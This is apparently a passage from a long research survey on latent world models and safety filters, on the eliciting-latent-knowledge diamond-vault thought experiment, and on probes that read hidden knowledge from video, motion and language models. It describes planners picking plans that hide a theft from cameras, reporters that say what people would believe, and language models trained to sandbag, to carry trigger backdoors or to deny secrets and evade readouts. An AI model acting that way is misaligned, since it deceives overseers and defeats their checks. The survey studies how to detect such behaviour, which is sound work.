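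The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent state, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the safety encoder's. These figures depend on how finely the latent states are grouped. With twice as many groups, they fell to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%.

Trained classifiers can make distinctions within a cell, so the actual filters refused far fewer safe actions. On logged test data, the planner-state filter refused 30% of them, the joint filter 32% and the safety-encoder filter 16%. The difference also reflects how easily a small classifier can use each latent state. When the same classifier received the simulator's true state, including the block's exact position, it still refused 26%.

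All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended. But the planner-state filter accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, compared with 11.6% for the joint filter and 2.9% for the safety-encoder filter. The walls never move, so a filter can learn to avoid them from the ball's position alone. The planner-state filter's good results on wall hazards keep its overall rate low despite its poor results on the block.

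The researchers then let the planner steer the ball through 150 episodes with each filter. In 109 of these, the goal was on the ball's side of the block, so the ball could reach it. The first two result columns cover these 109 episodes, and the last two cover all 150.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True state from the simulator | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
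| Planner-state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Joint | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety-encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The planner-state filter prevented most collisions with the block without detecting where the block was, much as the colour-only robot spilled less rice by refusing to pour. With the safety-encoder filter, the ball rarely hit the block and reached as many goals as it did without a filter. But it hit walls more often than with the other two learned filters, perhaps partly because it kept moving. The calibration used random pushes, so its guarantee does not extend to the pushes a planner chooses.

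These results come from one maze and one world model, with one training run each for the planner's encoder and the jointly trained encoder. The separate encoder fixes only the filter. The planner still uses a latent state that omits the block, so it can't plan a route around it, and a preview decoded from that state wouldn't show the block.

### Why training lets the block go

The planner's world model learned partly by predicting its own next latent state. The error for one step is

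‖pred(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖², where z_{t+1} = enc(o_{t+1}).

The encoder produces both the starting point and the target for the model's prediction. If it drops a fact, the target lacks that fact too, and the model has less to predict. Training with an image decoder would penalise the model for a missing block, but the prediction error used here never compares the latent state with the image.

The easiest solution would be to drop everything, so training needs a second objective that prevents collapse. Maes and colleagues use one that pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that this does not guarantee that the important facts survive. Two invented quantities illustrate the proof. At every step, u doubles and s halves, and the robot's action is added to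 both:

u_{t+1} = 2u_t + a_t and s_{t+1} = ½s_t + a_t.

Suppose s has a bell-shaped distribution in the training data, and the encoder keeps only s, rescaled to the required spread. The model can then predict its next latent state perfectly, because the next s depends only on the present s and the action. Both training objectives are at their best possible values. But if the robot takes no action, a u of 0.01 grows to more than 10 in ten steps, and this growth does not show in the latent state.

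The proof shows that training can discard such a quantity, but not that it always will. In a pole-balancing task, a simple controller working from latent states trained in this way failed in all ten trials. With the same world models, planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials, so the models had kept enough information about the pole for that kind of planning.

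Toso and colleagues propose training the model to reconstruct a sequence of actions from the latent states before and after it. They prove that, for linear systems, perfect reconstruction means the encoder keeps everything the actions can change over the length of the sequence. With this objective, the simple controller succeeded in all ten trials.

The maze's world model comes from this paper, and Mootz and colleagues trained it with this objective. But pushes move only the ball, so the guarantee does not cover the block. The block's position helps predict the ball's motion only when the two collide, which was apparently too weak a training signal for the encoder to keep that position.

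An encoder may also drop something because it is hard to predict. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tested this with a small patch in the corner of an image. The patch changed at random and determined which action earned a reward. When the encoder was trained on latent prediction, a linear probe could read the patch correctly only 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Enlarging the latent state from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised this to just 56%. Training the encoder to reconstruct random actions did not help, because the actions had no effect on the patch. Encoders trained to reconstruct the image or predict the reward kept the patch perfectly.

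This can't be why the maze model lost the block, which stays still throughout an episode and is trivial to predict. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite tendency, in which a model can achieve a low prediction error by filling its latent state with things that hardly change, such as the background, and leaving out what matters for the task. That tendency could have preserved the block. A likely reason it did not is that the maze model uses action reconstruction in place of an objective that spreads out the latent states, so training does little to reward encoding how one episode's maze differs from another's. Mootz and colleagues cite both papers by Toso and co-authors as explanations of how encoders can lose information, but they did not test why the model lost the block.

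A model can predict accurately and perform well despite such losses. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a latent world model faithful only if it gives different states of the world different latent states and its predictions match what the encoder produces after the action. A collapsed model can meet the second condition while failing the first. They also found that models could earn high rewards even when their latent predictions were inaccurate after just a few steps.

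The cart-and-pole experiments in *Latent Safety Filters* support the same conclusion. When encoders were trained to keep the cart's position, it could be read from the latent state with an error of less than one centimetre, compared with about 14 centimetres for the other encoders. Yet their latent prediction errors were, if anything, slightly larger.

In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) measured this trade-off on videos of robot arms. They trained an image encoder and decoder both to reconstruct each frame and to make the next latent state predictable. As they raised the weight on predictability from 0 to 0.7, the share of latent variation that a linear predictor could not explain fell from 21% to 7%, while the reconstruction error rose by 54%. This error is an average over whole images, so it does not show whether the lost detail was a shadow or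 an obstacle.

### Pictures that borrow from the starting image

To ease the trade-off, Scardecchia and Yang gave the decoder an earlier frame as well as the latent state, so the latent state no longer had to encode what that frame showed. With a weight of 0.5 on predictability, the new decoder's reconstructions were as good as those of an ordinary decoder trained for reconstruction alone, and about half as much of the latent variation was unpredictable. But the decoder came to rely on the earlier frame. Disabling that input made the reconstruction error about five times as large at a weight of 0.7, but less than twice as large with no weight on predictability.

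When this system predicts a video, it uses the starting image as the earlier frame. The decoder can copy a block from that image into every later frame, even if the predicted latent states do not contain the block. The preview can therefore show the block without getting it from the latent state, as a live camera picture does when a path is drawn over it.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) warn in *Pre-training Contextualized World Models with In-the-wild Videos for Reinforcement Learning* that their model's latent state may not capture the positions of stationary target objects, because the decoder also receives a frame from the video that can supply them. The component that chooses actions receives only the latent state. To counter this, they train the latent state to predict the task's reward, which protects information about an object the robot has to reach but not about an obstacle that the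 reward ignores.

The risk is smaller if the predictor also receives the starting image. In *Inertial Video World Models* (2026), the decoder draws every frame from two codes, a fixed one for the starting image and a predicted one for what changes. The predictor also has access to the fixed code, so the obstacle can influence the predicted motion, though this isn't guaranteed.

Suppose a preview shows the ball passing just beside the block. The planner may have steered around the block. Alternatively, the planner may have worked from a latent state without the block while the decoder copied it from the starting image, in which case the ball misses it only by luck. These explanations can be distinguished with a pair of scenes that differ only in the block's position, where the second scene puts the block in the ball's original path. A planner that takes the block into account should change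 its plan in the second scene.

A copied obstacle is still useful to a person, who may notice that the planned path runs through it. But copying can also hide the harm. In the reach for the plate, a decoder that copied the glass from the starting image could show it still standing after the elbow had knocked it to the floor.

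## The diamond vault: a predictor that knows more than its camera shows

If a preview copies a glass from the starting image and still shows it standing after it has fallen, the next camera picture would reveal the error. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which the preview matches the later camera pictures in every detail, although the plan ends in a theft. The paper was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation.

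### A theft the camera does not show

An AI system operates the sensors and machinery in a building that holds a diamond. The system's predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera will record if the system carries them out. People rate how good these predicted videos look, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A planner then searches for the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted video.

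Suppose one plan locks a robber out, and another lets him put a screen showing a perfect picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then leave with the real one. For both plans, the predictor outputs the same video of a diamond on its pedestal, and it correctly predicts what the camera will record. Both plans therefore get the same score, so the planner may choose the second because it finds that one first, even if it isn't aiming at theft.

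This is a clear case of an unreported harm. The predicted internal states differ, because one includes a screen and a robber, but the previews are identical. With a blurry decoder, an engineer could hope that a better one would show the missing glass. Here a better decoder would only show the screen in more detail. The decoder correctly predicts the camera image, but its designers were wrong to make that its task.

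The people in charge also have the list of actions, and a powerful enough reader could work out the theft from it. They can't extract that information themselves, so for them the list is like the encrypted message in Xu and colleagues' account of usable information.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan could fool all the sensors together. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

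### Two reporters

They propose adding a second output, called a reporter, to the predictor. The reporter receives the predictor's internal state and a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answers "no" while the video shows a diamond, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

The reporter has to learn from examples with known answers. People can provide the answers for simple plans, such as those of a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious. Researchers hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer correctly when nobody can check its answers.

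To see how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities describing how. The human net might have one variable for the diamond's location. The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, representing what occupies that point.

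A *direct translator* converts one net into the other. It searches the predictor's points for the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor's state, and applies a model of human judgement to predict what a person would conclude from them.

Four invented plans show when the two differ:

| Plan | Diamond still in the vault | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
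|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | Yes | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the doors open | No | Robber takes the diamond | No | No |
| Tape a snapshot over the lens, then open the doors | No | Crooked snapshot, tape visible | No | No |
| Fit a perfect screen, then open the doors | No | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

People can label the first three plans correctly, so these can serve as training examples. Both reporters get all three right and differ only on the perfect screen. With a thousand more examples like the first three, both would still have zero training error, so the scores would not show which reporter the training had produced.

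Adding the perfect screen to the training examples would make things worse. The people labelling it would see a diamond and write "yes", and training would penalise the direct translator for correctly answering "no". Even one such mistake favours the human simulator, because it reproduces human mistakes.

### Three attempts to train the right one

Christiano and colleagues examine training strategies through a game. A "builder" proposes a strategy, and a "breaker" looks for any conceivable situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. Three rounds show why the problem is hard to solve.

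A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result, knowing which trick was used. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will think nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough person, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter errs only when the operator's trick has also fooled the predictor. The direct translator errs in those cases too, so the two again perform equally well. The reporter will still miss a plan that corrupts the camera's memory through a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that explaining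 a fact to people takes as little computing power as training a predictor to exploit it.

Training could penalize complexity, so that it selects the simpler of two reporters that fit the examples equally well. This ought to favor a direct translator, which only has to map the predictor's variables to human concepts, over a human simulator, which must contain a whole model of how people think about the world.

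This works if the predictor is small. As the predictor grows, however, the dictionary may keep getting longer, while the human simulator stays the same size because its size depends on the people it simulates. Translating from rigid objects to "diamond" is easy, but translating from atoms or fields takes many more steps. For a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be simpler than the dictionary.

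**A penalty for reading late results.** The predictor has to compute what happens in the room before it can compute the video, so a reporter that needs the finished video is suspect. Training could penalise reporters more for using results that the predictor computes later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft.

The breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera so that no clue can ever appear, before deciding whether to steal the diamond. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. A bad reporter can save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

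None of these counterexamples shows that a strategy would fail in practice, and Christiano and colleagues found that some strategies held up better than others. For instance, they could not rule out that a penalty on computing time would work with cleverly chosen training questions, because a direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* ("ELK" is short for eliciting latent knowledge) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that survived the known counterexamples. ARC suspected that better data would not be enough unless training also took account of the model's internal structure.

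### Honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamond shapes for rewards. An arrow into a decision marks something the decision-maker can observe. In the vault example, the diamond's location influences the video, and the video influences the reward for an answer. No arrow runs directly from the location to the reward, because the people who grade the answers can't see the diamond itself.

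The diagram of the real world may differ from the agent's own model of it, and this separates truth from honesty. An answer y to a question about Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′,

where Pr_A is the probability in the agent's own model and o is what the agent observes. In an example from the paper, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they get an offside call wrong and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful.

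Under this definition, an honest answer is a best guess, so it is a weak safety warning. A reporter whose model gives theft a 40% chance is honest if it answers that the diamond is safe. The rice-pouring arm without touch sensing had to stop at a predicted spill probability of 2%, even though the honest answer to "Will it spill?" would have been "no". Friedl and colleagues note that the definition would have to change if someone took the question as a request for a probability.

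Their positive result gives conditions under which the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The agent's observation o must leave only one possible value of Y. The agent must also be capable enough to come close to the best possible reward under every change in the environment, including changes it never met in training. The result also requires, as technical conditions, that the best way to answer depends on how the environment behaves and that the answer does not affect anything the reward depends on. The last condition may fail once a planner acts on the answers.

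The proof builds on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that such an agent must have learned a nearly correct model of its environment. If the agent's reward is within δ of the best possible, its probabilities are off by at most a constant times δ. The true answer has an actual probability of 1, so for small enough δ the agent gives it a probability above ½ and considers it the most probable answer. Graders who reward true answers therefore also reward honest ones.

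If graders make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will give the graders' answer instead of its own. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a broader term for the human simulator. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method does not favor one agent over another when both do equally well.

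The paper's title suggests more than the theorem proves. If two agents tie and the method may return either, it may return the bad one, but the theorem doesn't give the probability of that. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that break the tie by looking inside the model, as penalties on complexity or late results are meant to do. It is mainly useful for showing that a solution needs some way to break the tie.

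The formalism also leaves out what Christiano and colleagues consider a core difficulty. It assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. It does not cover questions about causes, and the paper offers no solutions.

### Whether there is an answer to translate

If a predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, one could search those points to find out whether the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues worry most about predictors whose variables match human concepts only in a messy way, or not at all. If nothing in a model corresponds to "diamond", it's unclear what a correct translation would be, or whether there is one. Friedl and colleagues raise the same question and leave it open.

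In an example from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, people believe that bad air causes flu, while a predictor models viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was bad air. The answer could be "yes", if "bad air" refers to the real cause of the pattern people describe that way, or "no", if it refers to the chemistry of the air. Christiano and colleagues lean towards "yes" but exclude such cases from the problem. They ask only for answers to concrete questions that would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened, such as whether a diamond has left a building or whether a glass will fall off a table.

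They have no formal definition of knowledge either, and leave the decision to human judgement. Their informal criteria are stricter than the definition of a represented harm, which requires only that the latent states differ. A feature of the predictor's computation must be reliably correlated with the fact, and that correlation must be a reason its predictions are good. The first condition can hold without the second. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) points out that a probe can read a quantity even when a world model's forecasts don't depend on it. The paper also notes that forecasts can depend on a quantity no linear probe can read.

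### Whether the worst case is the right test

In ARC's game, a single conceivable failure defeats a strategy, however unlikely that failure is. Christiano and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that a method that works on today's systems may break down soon after AI surpasses people, with little warning and little time to find another. Testing ideas on paper is also faster than running experiments. But ARC concedes in its prize announcement that the situations where a strategy fails "may or may not come up in practice".

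There is some reason to expect better results in practice. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's flawed labels correct some of the flaws. If "report what is there" is simpler than "report what a person would think", training may find the direct translator without any special penalty. But the same preference makes honest reporting less likely when the mistakes in the labels follow a simple rule, such as "agree with the user".

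What matters most, in my example of the vault as much as in a real robot, is how hard the planner searches.

Suppose a planner considers 100,000 plans against a skilled robber. Ten keep the diamond safe, 90 hide its theft completely, and the rest visibly fail. A human simulator is wrong about only 90 plans, so it is 99.91% accurate, but 90 of the 100 plans it approves end in theft. A planner that tries only a few ordinary movements will rarely find a plan that hides the theft, so a reporter that is usually right may be good enough, but the case for worst-case guarantees gets stronger as the search widens.

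### Tests on language models

Researchers have built something close to a reporter for language models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). These oracles have a problem much like that of the human simulator. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text alone. An oracle can also fail to express information the activations contain, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

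*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) shows on eight models that a simpler readout can tell hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. The idea comes from a police technique in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys, and examiners look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gave each model multiple-choice questions and recorded its activations at the end of every answer option. On questions the model could answer, he averaged the difference between the activations for the correct option and those for the wrong ones. This average gives a direction in activation space. For a new question, the option whose activations lie furthest along that direction counts as the one the model recognises.

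When instructed to give wrong answers, the models did, but the readout still identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the readout was right 28% to 40% of the time on questions the models could not answer. Its accuracy was 85% on a model trained to answer wrongly unless its prompt contained a trigger, and 63% on a subtler version that imitated a weaker model.

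Dingeto then tested models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The readout fell to about its level on questions the model had never been able to answer. The readout separates a fact the model doesn't report from one that is missing, at least for this kind of reader, even though the wrong answers look the same from outside. Other researchers have restored some unlearned knowledge with light further training, so traces of it may remain that the readout can't use. A model trained specifically to evade the readout can also defeat it.

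The test does not show which of the two reporters Dingeto's readout resembles. On exam questions, a well-informed person would choose the correct option, so a direction that tracks expert opinion would score as well as one that tracks the truth. Telling them apart would require questions on which the model is right and the experts are wrong, and nobody has labels for those questions.

Harris and colleagues tried to influence which kind of answer a model learns to give. Their model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was correct, and they made the reward deliberately faulty. Correcting a wrong sum earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned s points, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Each prompt included a label for how easily the evaluator was swayed, and this label corresponded to s. After training, they gave the model a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who could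 not be swayed at all.

The model then agreed with 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% after the same training without labels. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in the other three it stayed about as agreeable as before. The equivalent for the vault would be to tell the reporter how good each human judge is and then ask it to answer for a perfect judge. It is unknown whether a model can extrapolate that far on questions harder than one-digit sums.

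Sometimes there are easier ways to get at hidden knowledge than reading activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. An auditor model then had to guess the secret. Reading the trained model's internal state helped the auditor, but having the trained model continue a reply that already began to reveal the secret helped more. A predictor that outputs only video has no reply to continue, so the vault's owners would still need a reporter.

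### When the predictor has missed the theft

A reporter can't reveal a theft that the predictor never modelled. The maze robot's latent state was nearly the same wherever the block stood, so a direct translator could only report the model's wrong estimate. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, its answer would be honest but untruthful. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge such cases, noting that the human operator's tricks may sometimes fool the predictor too.

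They argue that a predictor that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must somehow represent the tampering. This is convincing when the picture depends on how the tampering works. But a predictor would also output a picture of the diamond in place if it had only learned that the diamond usually stays there, so a correct preview doesn't prove that the predictor represents the tampering.

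The argument is also stronger for the tampering than for the theft. Once a perfect screen covers the lens, the diamond's location no longer affects the video. Training a predictor only to predict video then does little to make it track that location, just as training did little to make the maze model track the block. The predictor's state may therefore reveal whether the camera shows what is really in the room even when it doesn't reveal where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues note that a reliable answer about the camera would be enough to reject the plan.

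## Video, motion and driving models tested for knowledge their output does not show

In the vault thought experiment, the predictor's state contains the theft by assumption. Researchers can measure whether a working model's internal state contains more than its output, and in 2026 several groups tried this on models that generate videos, human movements and driving paths. They disagree about what the measurements mean.

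### An estimate of the result at every step

Nearly all of these models are diffusion models or close relatives. In training, the software adds noise to real examples, and a network learns to estimate what it must remove to recover them. To generate something new, the software starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Keystone*, give the formula for one common type. If x is the current noisy sample, σ the noise level (which falls from 1 to 0), c the user's instruction and v the network's output, then

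x̂₀ = x − σ v(x, σ, c)

is the model's present estimate of the finished result. The next step moves x only part of the way towards this estimate. Going from σ = 0.8 to σ = 0.6, for example, covers a quarter of the distance. The last step goes to σ = 0 and covers all of it, so the last estimate is the finished result.

Video generators denoise compressed video, so their estimate of the clean video must be decoded into frames, which can be done at any step to give a preview. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that early previews are blurry because the best estimate is an average over all the clean samples that could have produced the noisy one.

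### Video generators run backwards

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, asked whether video generators distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones. They used existing test clips, such as ones in which an object passes behind a screen and either reappears or vanishes. A generator normally turns noise into video, so it has no internal states for a clip that someone else made. To obtain these states, Esmati and colleagues ran the process in reverse, from the compressed clip back to noise in 100 small steps, and recorded the activations of every layer along the way.

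They then averaged each layer's activations over the whole clip and trained a linear probe to label the clip possible or impossible. At the halfway point between noise and video, probes on the generator WAN-1.3B were right 81.27% of the time, averaged over its layers and over two sets of test clips. The figure for V-JEPA 2, an encoder that learns by predicting latent states, was 71.36%. Probes on the compressed video that the generator takes as input scored 50%, which is chance. Esmati and colleagues, whose subtitle says such models "know more than they show", concluded that the generator constructs the physical information itself.

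The result depends on using small steps. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the clip with only a mild loss of quality, but accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. On a harder set of clips with realistic scenes and moving cameras, all the generators and encoders scored between about 55% and 68%, and the generators did not generally outscore the encoders.

Their lead also depends on the kind of probe. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared one generator, LTX-Video, with five encoders on two sets of clips. With linear probes, LTX-Video came first on one set and second on the other. With probes that could relate different moments of a clip, it came last on both.

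A more basic difficulty is that the impossible events the probe detects, such as a ball vanishing, are visible in the clips. The experiment shows that the activations register such events in a video the model is given, but to support the subtitle, it would have to show that they register something missing from the video the model generates. Esmati and colleagues rely on other evidence that generators often produce physically impossible videos, but a model's activations can register an error in a clip it is given without registering errors in the clips it generates.

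Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, used generated videos that people had rated for physical common sense. They found a much weaker signal. Their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.68, where AUC is the probability that a plausible video scores higher than an implausible one and 0.5 is guessing. Using it to drop bad candidates early still cut computing time by 37% on one generator, with no loss of physical consistency. But people rated the videos by watching them, so the labels can't cover faults that the videos don't show.

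### The same reader for the layers and for the estimate

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, looked for hidden physical knowledge in models that turn a sentence into six seconds of human movement, and reports finding almost none.

The argument starts from the data-processing inequality. At each step the network computes its estimate from the activations a and the noisy input x, so for any fact y about the finished motion

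I(y; x̂₀) ≤ I(y; a, x).

In this sense every diffusion model "knows" at least as much as it shows, and no experiment is needed to establish this. Experiments can measure how much information a given kind of reader can use from the activations and from the estimate. If a probe of the activations outperforms some reader of the estimate, the estimate may lack the information, or its reader may be worse at extracting it.

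Motion models suit this test because their output is a list of joint positions, from which the physics follows by calculation. Ghorbani used two versions of a model called MDM, which take 50 and 1,000 steps, and a third model, MotionDiffuse. Each produced 3,000 motions from 250 prompts, plus 2,940 from prompts that mostly involve jumping. From the joints Ghorbani calculated, among other things,

- balance, meaning how far the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its speed, lies inside or outside the area covered by the feet;
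- flight, meaning whether both feet are off the ground; and
- the fall rate of jumps, which comes from fitting a parabola to the height of the centre of mass in the air and should be about 9.81 m/s².

Readers then tried to predict these properties of the finished motion from the information available a fifth of the way through. The scores below are for the 50-step model. R² is the share of variation that a reader explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

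| What the reader used | Balance (R²) | Fall rate of jumps (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Same quantity calculated from the estimate | 0.784 | 0.152 |
| One layer, linear probe | 0.850 | 0.374 |
| Estimate, tuned reader | 0.889 | 0.351 |
| One layer, tuned reader | 0.863 | 0.427 |
| Estimate and layer together, tuned reader | 0.889 | 0.428 |

The first two rows show the usual comparison, in which only the layer has a trained reader. That comparison suggests that the layer contains knowledge about balance that the estimate lacks. For the last three rows, Ghorbani gave the layer and the estimate the same choice of linear and nonlinear readers and tuned them in the same way. The estimate then did better than the layer on balance, and adding the layer to the estimate did not improve the result. Across all three models, the gain from adding the layer was at most 0.01 for balance and flight.

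This null result could also mean that the method is too weak to find anything. To check, Ghorbani hid an artificial signal among the layer's activations, worth only 0.005 in R² to a linear reader of balance. The method detected it as a gain of 0.013. For flight, the overall score was already so close to perfect that even a signal four times as large barely changed it. A score that compared only motions from the same prompt at the same moment did detect the artificial signal, and the real layer again added nothing to that score.

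For the fall rate, by contrast, adding the layer raised R² from 0.351 to 0.428, a gain of about 0.08, and the 1,000-step model showed nearly the same gain. On MotionDiffuse the gain was only 0.025, and it disappeared in one of two repeat fits. MDM's layers therefore held some usable information about how fast a jump would fall before the estimate showed it. The gain shrank to 0.043 at 40% of the way through and to less than 0.02 at 60%. By 80%, Ghorbani could no longer distinguish it from zero.

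A gain of this kind has to vanish by the last step, because the last estimate is the finished motion, from which Ghorbani calculates the fall rate. Anyone who has that estimate can do the same calculation and get the exact answer, so the layers can add nothing. The same is true of any property that follows from the output alone. In such cases, an experiment can at most show that the layers predict the property better than the estimate does at earlier steps, and measure by how much and for how many steps.

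MDM's figures sometimes float a few centimetres above the floor. The estimate was good enough to predict this common, visible fault without any training. When the 50-step model's estimate showed floating a fifth of the way through generation, the finished motion floated in 80% of cases. This rule caught 59% of the motions that would float.

Ghorbani's conclusion depends on the readers used, and a stronger reader might still find something in the layers. Ghorbani also has not run the test on a video generator while it makes its own videos. The paper names this as the natural next step, with the decoded preview as the baseline.

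### What linear probes missed in the compressed video

Ghorbani re-examined one part of the video evidence, the finding that the compressed video contains no sign of whether an event is possible. Esmati and colleagues had not published the code for that comparison, so Ghorbani rebuilt it from their description, using 360 clips from one of their two test sets. The task was to identify which of two paired clips showed a possible event and which showed an impossible one.

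Linear probes of the compressed video were right 50% to 55% of the time, in line with the original finding. Ghorbani then divided the picture into a 4 by 4 grid and calculated the size of each cell's change from one frame to the next, ignoring its direction. A linear probe of these sizes was right 77.9% of the time, and 79.6% when it also received the grid values themselves. With shuffled labels, the same probe averaged 49.9%.

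An invented example shows how one nonlinear step can make such a difference. Suppose a cell has the value 1 when a ball is in it and 0 when it is empty. In one clip the ball leaves normally, and the cell's values are 1, 1, 0, 0. In another the ball vanishes, reappears and vanishes again, and the values are 1, 0, 1, 0. A linear probe can add and subtract these values, but the average is ½ in both clips, and the changes add up to −1 in both because each reappearance cancels a disappearance. Dropping the sign of each change, a nonlinear step that a linear probe cannot perform, gives totals of 1 for the first clip and 3 for the second.

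So the compressed video already contained the information, at least for these clips, as expected from the data-processing inequality. The generator's layers made it easier to extract.

The same reasoning applies to *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* by Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026). They simulated balls flying under different strengths of gravity and tried to read that strength from a single time slice. Linear probes of the compressed video explained 7% to 12% of the variation, while probes of three generators' layers explained 41% to 81%. The layers had combined information from several moments into a form that a linear probe could read. This finding is useful to anyone building a monitor, but it doesn't show that the video fails to reveal how strong gravity is.

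In Ghorbani's test, the improved reading of the compressed video was right only 62.1% of the time when the probe had to judge each clip without its partner. Esmati and colleagues' 81.27% is for this harder task, although it also covers a second set of clips. The generator's layers may therefore still be a much better place to probe than the compressed video.

### Five checks

Ghorbani recommends five checks before anyone concludes that a generator knows more than it shows:

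1. Read the model's own estimate as carefully as its layers, with the same kinds of reader and the same tuning. Report what each layer adds to the estimate, and plant an artificial signal to make sure that the method could detect a gain.
2. Compare samples that share a prompt or scene, because a reader can otherwise score well by recognising the prompt. Also vary the amount of training data. Ghorbani's pilot study, with 64 prompts, put the calculated balance ahead of the linear layer probe, and the larger study reversed the order.
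3. Try simple fixed calculations on the input, as well as linear probes, before declaring that a property is absent from it.
4. Find out what the target really measures. An early version of the gravity score mixed floating bodies with falling ones, and since most of the frames came from floating bodies, it mainly measured whether a body floated at all.
5. If the purpose is to stop bad samples early, compare the probe with a score of the decoded preview, and work out how much a perfect detector would save. For floating motions, even a perfect detector would have saved only 7% to 23% of the computing.

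Work on image generators shows why the first and last checks are needed. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a trained probe that predicts the quality of a finished image a fifth of the way through generation. The probe's predictions typically had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the final scores, compared with about 0.52 for a standard judge applied to the decoded preview. Guo, Wei and Jing concluded that early assessment requires dedicated probes, but the judge had not been trained on unfinished images.

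Fan and colleagues also judged previews, but they asked a general-purpose model specific questions, such as whether the picture contained exactly four bananas, rather than asking for one overall score. From previews at step 8 of 40, this judge ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 86% of the time on counting tasks, compared with 52% for ImageReward, a common judge trained on finished images. On the relative position of objects, the figures were 87% and 57%. Blurry previews therefore contain a good deal of information that the usual judges miss. But Fan and colleagues used different tasks from Guo and colleagues and did not probe activations, so their results can't show how much of the probe's lead would remain against this judge.

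### Choosing a driving path after one step

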